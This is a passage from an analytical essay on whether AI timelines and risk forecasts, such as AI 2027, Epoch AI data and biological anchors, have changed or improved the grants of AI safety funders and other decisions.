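Using the 0.85 points in this way requires some care because the figure applies to a world in which AI has already given half of non-experts a dangerous skill. The safeguards would presumably prevent less harm if AI had not done so. The figure also combines the safeguards of AI companies with those of companies that sell genetic material, so an AI company can't tell how much its own safeguards contribute. And participants who imagine strict screening laws may also imagine a government that is more careful in other ways, in which case the laws alone would achieve less than the forecast implies.

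Most participants had expected the condition in the second row, AI matching the virologists, to be met only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met it by April 2025. An expert who had given the median answer to both questions, and still agreed with both answers, should then have raised their risk estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

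A later survey suggests that experts may not have done so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Some respondents may also have thought that a written test is a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory. Even so, a company that had planned to tighten its safeguards when AI passed the test would want to know whether the forecasters still believed that passing it made such an outbreak five times as likely.

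The survey was mainly meant to show how forecasters would react to a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use several AI models from mid-2025. All three central tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete them.

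Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the results and asked again about the outbreak. Of the 65 who took part the second time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the other group did.

The estimates therefore moved in a sensible direction in response to the evidence, and would have moved the other way for a different result, as we would hope from people informing a decision. But the survey recorded beliefs, and Parry and colleagues don't name a company or government that was waiting for the answer. The fall would change a regulator's choice only if the regulator's break-even point lay between 0.2% and 0.3%.

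### How Epoch AI counts its impact

Epoch AI publishes more about its influence than most forecasting groups, and much of that material is about reach. Its *2024 Impact Report* counted 229,000 website users in 2024, and its report for 2025 counted 987,000. The earlier report also counted more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports for 2024, while the later one counted 107 for 2025 and described this as twice the 2024 figure. Epoch presumably became stricter about which mentions were notable, so comparing the two published totals doesn't show whether its coverage rose or fell.

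Even if these figures were consistent, they would measure only how widely Epoch's work had spread. One of the four mentions that Epoch highlighted for 2025 was in *AI 2027*, so part of its reach is other forecasters using its data.

In its 2024 report, Epoch linked a forecast to a type of decision only once. It had studied whether shortages of power, chips or data would stop AI companies from scaling up training, and concluded that they could probably keep scaling until 2030. Epoch wrote that the study was "already helping governments plan for the infrastructure needed for AI development". The US Congressional Budget Office discussed the study, but Epoch named no government that had built or approved anything differently. The report's testimonials are general praise from well-known people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

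For 2025, Epoch surveyed people about how its research had supported their work. It published ten of the replies but not the number of people it had asked. Six respondents described citing Epoch, learning from it or trusting it, including one who had turned its statistics into flashcards. The other four, including Muehlhauser in his reply about timelines, named a particular task for which someone had used Epoch's work.

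Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the company was using a method called Rosetta Stone to understand its internal models, and that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method, which puts the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. A company can then compare two models that never took the same tests, because a given score counts for more on a harder benchmark. It can also measure how fast AI is improving and project the trend forward.

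Google DeepMind had commissioned the work from Epoch and helped to write it, which makes Shah's reply less independent. But the company was willing to pay for the method and then used it, although it mainly used the measurement. Shah said that colleagues were also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, and that he wasn't yet sure whether the company would use the result. He didn't name any decision that the measurements had changed.

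The two remaining uses also rely on Epoch's measurements. Lifland used Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone work, to estimate the recent rate of software progress for the AI Futures Project's next model. That makes the model better informed but doesn't show that it improves decisions. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, which works on AI policy in Germany, relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on German strategy, and said that the report had informed conversations with senior policy-makers. The database records hardware, so Fox could compare Germany with other countries without taking a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

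Epoch therefore has decent evidence that people find its data useful, but very little evidence that its forecasts improved anyone's decisions. Good data could also substitute for a forecasting model. For example, a minister who learns that Germany has few AI chips can decide to buy more without knowing how likely AI research is to be automated by 2030.

### What Epoch's clients and funders are willing to pay

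Paying for forecasting work is stronger evidence of its value than praising it, because the client gives up money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. Some of these clients wanted advice that could affect decisions, while others wanted a benchmark or a test of their model, which a company can use for publicity as well as planning. The investors' fees are probably the clearest evidence that a client expected to make better decisions, but Epoch doesn't report the fees or the investments that followed.

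The largest payment is the $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving. The funder's earlier grants to Epoch since 2022 totalled about $25 million. In October it gave Epoch $22.7 million, about a third of the renewal and more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

We can use the buying price of information to estimate how useful Epoch would have to be. If Coefficient Giving spent $22.7 million of this year's roughly $1 billion for AI safety on data, the data would need to make the remaining $977 million about 2.3% more effective to cover their cost. The informative model in the S and L example raised the funder's expected return by almost 10%, so 2.3% may be achievable. The required improvement is even lower once we count the benefits to other funders, companies and governments, because Epoch publishes most of its work.

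Nobody has published an estimate of how much the forecasts improve decisions. Coefficient Giving describes Epoch as a public source of truth about where AI is heading, which is a reason to fund it even if no single grant depends on its data. Treating the renewal of Epoch's funding as proof that the data are worth the money would be circular.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on advanced AI

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours made the decision with the clearest alternative. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Until then it had divided its effort among several global problems, and by default it would presumably have continued to do so. It kept its existing advice on other subjects online but planned to put most of its new effort into AI.

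One of the main reasons 80,000 Hours gave in the announcement was its forecast that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this on the growth in resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. It also argued that there was a limited period in which to influence the technology, before governments and companies settled the laws and norms around it, and that it was well placed to help more people do so in that time.

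This is better evidence of instrumental use than a testimonial because the organisation publicly explained its choice at the time, and the change followed from the reason it gave. If advanced AI may arrive within five years, an adviser has less time to help people prepare for it. The second reason also depends on timelines, since a period lasting until 2060 would not require such a sudden change.

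However, the forecast was an argument based on several trends, and 80,000 Hours did not attribute it to any one timelines model. The organisation had also ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already considered AI their top priority, so the change took it further in a direction it already favoured. "Plausible" also covers a wide range of probabilities, so a more precise estimate might not have altered the decision.

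The benefit depends on what people would have done without the advice. Someone who moves from pandemic prevention to AI safety because of the new focus gives up whatever they would have achieved against pandemics, while people who already planned to work on AI gain only better guidance. 80,000 Hours could learn something about both groups by asking people for their plans before advising them and checking their careers a few years later.

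## What could be learned by comparing funders?

A similar organisation that ignored the forecast would give a rough idea of what 80,000 Hours would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Ideally, two foundations would start with the same budget, applicants and views about AI, and only one would begin using a timelines model. If both then faced the same events, the difference in what their grants achieved would be an estimate of the model's decision value.

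Real foundations differ from the start, so a researcher would compare how much each one changed. Suppose the foundation with the model raises the share of its money going to short-timelines projects from 40% to 52%, while the other goes from 38% to 45%. The estimated effect of the model is (52 − 40) − (45 − 38), or 5 percentage points, assuming both shares would have changed by the same amount without the model.

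That would show that the model changed the grants, which is easier to establish than whether it improved them. With the returns of S and L from the earlier example, moving $5 million from L to S gains 35 units if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and loses 20 if it doesn't. The outcome will be the same for every foundation. A study of fifty foundations would measure the shift in grants much more precisely than a study of two, but it would still test the forecast against a single event.

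### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It combines the opinions of several outside "recommenders" using an algorithm called the S-Process. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. For every application, each recommender entered a function showing how useful the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Tallinn entered similar functions for the recommenders to set how much he would defer to each.

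The algorithm then allocates the recommenders' money in turns, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round. At each turn, a recommender's money goes to the organisation where the next dollar has the highest value under that recommender's function. That value falls as an organisation receives more, so later turns favour others. An applicant can do well with a few enthusiastic recommenders and no majority. In 2025, the Freedom Track's recommenders gave MIRI $1.56 million and the Main Track's gave it $46,000, although MIRI's president was a Main Track recommender, which may have limited what it could receive there.

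The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round, and the choice of recommenders matters a great deal. The three in the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million of the $34.33 million total, though the fund had estimated $2–4 million in advance. A researcher who saw the fund's grants change from one year to the next would therefore have trouble attributing the change to a forecast.

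Within a single round, though, the S-Process allows a nearly ideal comparison, because the recommenders see the same applications in the same months and allocate money from the same donor. The software can recalculate the grants for different ways of delegating to the recommenders, so the fund could rerun a round without a recommender who relied on a timelines model and list the grants that changed. The rerun would work best with the functions that recommenders entered before their discussions, because they revise those functions as they talk, and one person's forecast can spread to the rest.

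The fund doesn't publish enough information for outsiders to do this themselves. Its announcement gives the amounts each track recommended, but not each recommender's functions, timelines or reasons.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied more directly on personal judgment. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 until August 2026, when its managers decided to close it. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that the fund's grants were mostly assessed part-time by people whose main work was of the kind it supported, such as safety research or running organisations. The managers retired the name because they thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. A timelines model could have influenced those people without appearing in the fund's procedures.

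Its public records would not help much either. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives money in the field, the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) promises quarterly reports from the fund's successor that explain a selection of grants, with the first due before the end of the year, but it does not commit to recording which forecasts influenced the grants.

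Unlike the other two funders, Coefficient Giving has a large full-time staff, who often recruit grantees instead of choosing among applications. It has also said the most about how timelines affect its grants. The other two explain in their announcements how they choose grants, but don't mention any timelines model.

### Too few funders, too closely connected

Even a careful comparison of these three funders would prove very little. If only one of them used a model and the model had no effect, that funder would have a one-in-three chance of showing the largest shift towards short-timelines projects. With four users and four non-users, again if the model had no effect, the chance that all four users would shift more than every non-user is only 1 in 70. There are probably at least eight AI safety funders in the world, but not eight similar ones.

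The funders' budgets differ widely. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than ten times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. (Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers a different set of grants.) The average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, over its lifetime, $43,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. A funder that makes $43,000 grants to individuals can't respond to a forecast by building a large security organisation, so the same change in beliefs would affect its grants differently from a larger funder's.

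The funders also share people, and in 2026 they started to share a funding round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform that uses the S-Process and lets several funders pool their applications and evaluators. His tentative list for the first round had $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient Giving's main donor. The evaluators included the head of the Long-Term Future Fund, Yudkowsky and the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI. Habryka also hoped to recruit Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the best-known timelines modellers, who would then advise all of these donors.

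There is also no funder that the models haven't reached. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project and $750,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Coefficient Giving pays for much of Epoch's work. A funder that doesn't formally use a model will still have read the same reports as one that does, so comparing the two makes the model look less influential than it is. If the non-user reacted half as strongly as the user, the comparison would miss half of the effect.

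Joint funding causes a subtler problem, because what a funder pays depends on what others want to pay. When two funders on Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If funders giving $10 million and $5 million both want a project to have $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. If the larger funder loses interest, the smaller one pays the full $90,000, three times as much, even though its opinion of the project and of AI timelines hasn't changed.

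Funders outside the platform also affect each other. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving recognised many previous grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest list, and explained that good organisations can still have funding gaps because they want more than one donor. A project's absence from one funder's list may therefore mean only that another funder had already supported it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute. Of its $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project, $500,000 was a matching pledge and $95,000 was an advance it had already paid. Subtracting both leaves the $1.44 million that the AI Futures Project reported, so a researcher who overlooked them could record one grant at two different sizes.

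### Do funders act as if AI were decades away?

If a funder believed its own short timelines, we would expect its grants to reflect them. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed when its funding ran out, complains that many funders seem to act as if transformative AI were still decades away. The main evidence is that they prefer research to advocacy. By the ex-employee's estimates, AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding. The ex-employee argues that if there is a real chance of transformative AI within five years, putting nearly everything into more research is unwise when so few people are trying to turn existing ideas into law.

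The split between research and advocacy is poor evidence about anyone's timelines. Funders may avoid advocacy because it can backfire or because US law restricts how charities pay for lobbying. The Center also made mistakes, according to the complaint itself, such as hiring too quickly. More importantly, advocacy can take longer than research to have an effect. The Center held over 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, largely to build relationships that it hoped would be useful later, while research on how to stop someone stealing an AI model could be useful within months.

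A better test would be to sort grants by when the funder expected them to produce results, and compare the mix with the funder's stated probability of early transformative AI. Even this can mislead, because the best mix also depends on how well the funder thinks short-timelines projects work. In the S and L example with diminishing returns, a funder who puts the probability at 0.25 should give S 37% of the budget, and one who puts it at 0.5 should give S 64%. But if the second funder thinks short-timelines projects work only half as well as the example assumes, that funder should give S 31%. An outsider who saw only the grants would then wrongly conclude that the first funder thinks early AI is more likely than the second does.

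Testing the complaint would require each funder to provide a dated probability, the expected payoff date of each grant, and some estimate of how well the available short-timelines projects work. Without that estimate, a funder that doesn't believe its own forecast would look the same in the data as one that couldn't find anything good to fund quickly.

Hedging would also make the comparison harder to interpret, because a donor who expects AI soon can still sensibly give some money to projects that would matter if that forecast is wrong. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and expected to give $2–4 million in each. The fund says it wanted to diversify what it supports. Enhancing human intelligence so that people can keep pace with AI seems likely to take decades, but funding it need not mean that the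 fund expects AI to arrive late.

### Before and after a model's revision

Changes in a funder's grants are easier to interpret than its mix of grants at any one time. A funder that can split its budget should move money towards S when the probability of early AI rises, and back when that probability falls, however well it thinks S works. Comparing a funder with itself over time also avoids the differences in size and procedure that make funders hard to compare with each other.

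The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, and these revisions can be studied. The table gives medians unless otherwise noted, and separates the model's output from the modellers' own beliefs.

| Date of forecast | Model | Authors' own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder in December 2028 | Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2030, with Lifland's inputs | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: 2032 |
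| April 2026 | Revised inputs, including a faster trend in METR's time horizon | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Two more ways of dating the Automated Coder added | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, using only runs that match METR's latest estimate | All authors: Superhuman AI Researcher likely to arrive during 2027 |

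The December 2025 model forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model did. The dates in the table are closer together than that partly because the milestone changed. The previous model's date of December 2028 was for a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, so its date for an Automated Coder would have been earlier.

A funder has to decide whether to follow a model's output or the forecasters' own estimates, which can differ. Lifland distrusted the *AI 2027* model enough to put his own median more than a year later than the model's, and he later thought this adjustment had been right. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he felt it was too confident. A funder that followed the forecasters would have made different changes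 from one that followed the model, and an evaluator who didn't know which a funder was following could easily conclude that it was following neither.

By November, the model's results included several different dates. Lifland and colleagues got a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November as it would otherwise be. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These are all legitimate ways to answer the same question, so someone who wanted to show that a funder had followed "the model" could pick whichever date best fitted its grants. To prevent this, the funder would need to name its preferred output before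 the revision came out.

The bigger difficulty is that most of the 2026 revisions responded to news that every funder could see. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new AI models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A grantmaker who used Opus 4.6 every day could have reached a similar conclusion without reading the update.

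People could also check the forecasts without running a model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found in February that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the November forecasts. If a funder moved money towards short-timelines projects that month, METR might deserve the credit, and the funder might have done the same without the AI Futures Project.

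For this reason, the December 2025 revision is probably the best test of the series. It came with a substantially rebuilt model, while AI progress was not obviously slowing. A funder that followed the model had reason to move towards slower projects in early 2026, but one that only watched the news had little reason to do so. If a few funders had made that move and then reversed it after April, this would be strong evidence that the model was affecting their grants. The evidence would be stronger still if funders that ignored the model had not moved in either direction.

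That window lasted only three months, from the new model's release on 31 December to 2 April, when the authors moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round, and applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April. A recommender could have fully believed the December forecast and changed their mind before recommending a grant. Coefficient Giving can move faster, but many of its grants last for years, and a sensible funder wouldn't cancel a three-year commitment because a median forecast had moved for three months.

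The November revision is better timed for Lightcone Commons, which plans a round every three months. It aimed to make its first recommendations by 23 October and its next by about 23 January, so the revision falls between them. Applications carry over, so evaluators can consider some of the same projects in both rounds. Participating funders can also read records of the evaluators' discussions. Someone with access could check whether evaluators who cited the new forecast moved faster projects up their lists more than evaluators who didn't. METR's report would have influenced both groups, but somebody could at least make this comparison in the next few months.

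### What the grant records would need to contain

For either comparison, a researcher would need more than a list of recipients and amounts. The records for each grant should include:

- The date on which the funder made the decision, since the payment can come months later.
- When the funder expected the project to produce results, written down at the time. If nobody did this, people who don't know the date of the grant could estimate it from the proposal.
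- How much the funder was willing to give before it split the cost with others.
- Which forecast the funder consulted, if any, and whether it relied on the model's output or the authors' own views.
- The applications it turned down, because a funder's mix of grants can change just because different people applied.

Some of this information is already public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond the money Tallinn had provided, which partly shows what would have been funded next. Outsiders can also compile some information by hand. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one person looked through the websites of all 89 recommended organisations, assigned each to one or two causes, and found that 86% of the money went to AI.

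Sorting the same grants by time horizon would be much harder. The fund describes nearly every grant as "general support", and organisations rarely say on their websites whether their work would still be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2028. Two people would probably sort many of the grants differently, so a study would need to have at least two people sort them independently, and to report how often they agreed.

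Total spending is the easiest figure to find, but it can't replace this work. Suppose a funder's budget grows from $100 million to $300 million while a later forecast leads it to cut the share for S from 48% to 31%. Spending on S still rises, from $48 million to $93 million. Anyone looking at the totals would think the funder had become more worried about short timelines, when it had become less worried.

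This matters in 2026 because several budgets are growing for reasons unrelated to any model. Besides Coefficient Giving's expansion, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will go from $60 million to $350 million, and that the OpenAI Foundation will go from nothing to $250 million. The Transformative AI Fund argues for spending early so that there are enough organisations to absorb the wealth created by AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, however, expects to give $20–40 million, about the same as in 2025, although its recommenders have access to the same forecasts.

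## Would a record of accurate forecasts be enough?

Even complete grant records would show only that a model had changed where money went. To judge whether the change was wise, a funder would want to know how far to trust the forecast, and would naturally check the forecaster's track record. The best-known AI forecasts are now old enough to have one. But accuracy doesn't guarantee that a forecast will help anyone make a decision, and some inaccurate forecasts do help.

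### Accuracy without value, and value without accuracy

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then did not happen. A government that followed this rule would have a strong forecasting record, but if its plans already assumed no change, the forecasts would not alter its decisions.

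A forecaster's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its forecasts improve decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government faces 100 threats, two of which will become disasters that each do 30 units of harm. A precaution costs 1 unit per threat and always prevents the disaster, so it is worth taking when the risk is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. The average risk is 2%, so without forecasts the government takes no precautions. The table compares three forecasters by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

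| Forecaster | Brier score | Gain from following the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every threat 0% | 0.020 | 0 |
| Gives 20 threats 30%, including both real ones, and the rest 0% | 0.026 | +40 |
| Gives 20 threats 30%, chosen at random, and the rest 0% | 0.036 on average | −8 on average |

The forecaster who flagged both disasters is less accurate than the one who predicted nothing, because only 10% of the flagged threats were real, not the 30% forecast. But both figures are above the 3.3% threshold for acting, so the exaggeration does no harm, and the government spends 20 units to prevent 60 units of damage.

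Accuracy still matters, as the random forecaster shows. Changing a decision because of an uninformative forecast breaks even on average at best, and it loses on average if the default was the better option, as it was here and in the S and L example. The government would take 20 precautions whether it followed the second or the third forecaster, and it could learn only from the outcomes which one was worth following. A single accuracy score wouldn't be enough to decide whom to follow, because both of them score below a forecaster who is useless.

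### Biological anchors after six years

Most people who now publish detailed timelines models think that Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 was much too late. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and moved the year by which she gave a 15% chance from 2036 to 2030. She did so partly because she had changed what she was forecasting. She had earlier pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but came to think that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world.

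Nobody can score either median yet, because both dates are still in the future, but the inputs are easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's review, which compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%.

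Rough arithmetic shows the size of this error. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was around twelve orders of magnitude higher. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives about 13 years, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

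Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main component. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten finds it encouraging that correcting one or two numbers would have produced such a good forecast, but this would have helped a funder in 2020 only if the funder knew which numbers to correct. The model also gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median, so its range was too narrow as well as too late.

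Some experts still give dates close to Cotra's original one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by then would move the overall median to roughly 2057. If these experts are right, Cotra's original date was slightly early, but they were forecasting a different milestone from hers, and their short-range forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress.

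If the biological anchors forecast was too late, it could have harmed Open Philanthropy's grants only by keeping money in slow projects that should have gone to fast ones. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* agrees that the timelines were too long, mainly because they left out how much AI would speed up its own development. But the researcher thinks the funder made "a great call in hindsight", because it saw a real chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades and put a lot of effort into that possibility when almost everyone else acted as if it were far off. This is a sympathetic judgment from someone whose workplace the funder supported, and the funder's decision did not rest on biological anchors alone. Still, it is a plausible case of a good decision accompanied by a poor median forecast, because the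 decision required only a belief that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. At their February 2026 figure of 0.65, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

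That figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Grouping them by category first gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the 58–66% range was the better guide. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the *AI 2027* timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised. So whether progress was on schedule or about a third slower than predicted depends on which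 of the group's published forecasts is used.

Later results look better for the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) points out that the scenario forecast $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

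This is a strong record for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. *AI 2027* described the path its writers considered most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario, which makes the record stronger. But the team that produced it did most of the grading, and the 2025 predictions barely test the scenario's distinctive claim, that AI would take over AI research in 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. Someone who expected the same trends to flatten out in 2027 could have made very similar predictions for 2025.

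### Who has forecast AI best?

The 2022 tournament allows a comparison between groups because its participants forecast the same questions before anyone knew the answers. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
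| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

(The 2.3% lies between the 1% that Yudkowsky remembered and the 5% that a commenter found in the tournament report.)

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. On each question, the experts gave the real outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These results are far from independent, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models lies behind most or all of them. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they should lead someone who had trusted both groups equally to favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

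The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the current trend.

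The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, should eventually give a better answer. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says it looks forward to finding out which panellists were most accurate and what they believe about other topics, but it has not yet named the most accurate panellists.

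Early results mostly show forecasters underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

Todd, a panellist and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI researchers outside the panel were sometimes wrong by much more. In a December 2024 survey of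 over 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd's ranking comes from a period in which AI progress sped up, which favors anyone who habitually expects fast progress. It also doesn't hold for every question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's median dates for AI beating superforecasters at forecasting: 2028 for the superforecasters themselves, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026 AI had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters, who usually expect the slowest progress, were the closest on that question.

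Adjusting every forecast toward faster AI progress would have helped with benchmarks but made forecasts about biological risk worse. In Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters already expected AI to help novices far more than it did. The bias may also change over time. When Prieto checked an earlier set of AI forecasts on Metaculus, they only narrowly beat chance, but he found no overall tendency to predict progress too early or too late.

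### Short questions and long ones

Funders would most like to know whose forecasts about catastrophe to believe, and accuracy on short-range questions has so far not helped them decide. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low estimates. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, too late to inform most of the grants that funders are now considering.

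Waiting for the catastrophe questions to be resolved would not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who worked together to find out why they disagreed. The "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to learn from the result. If it doesn't, the skeptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. After more than 70 years of waiting, someone who started out undecided between the groups would be about 56% confident in the skeptics.

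The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. This is a sensible way around the problem, but it can only show whether people change their minds as they said they would, not whether their new estimates are right.

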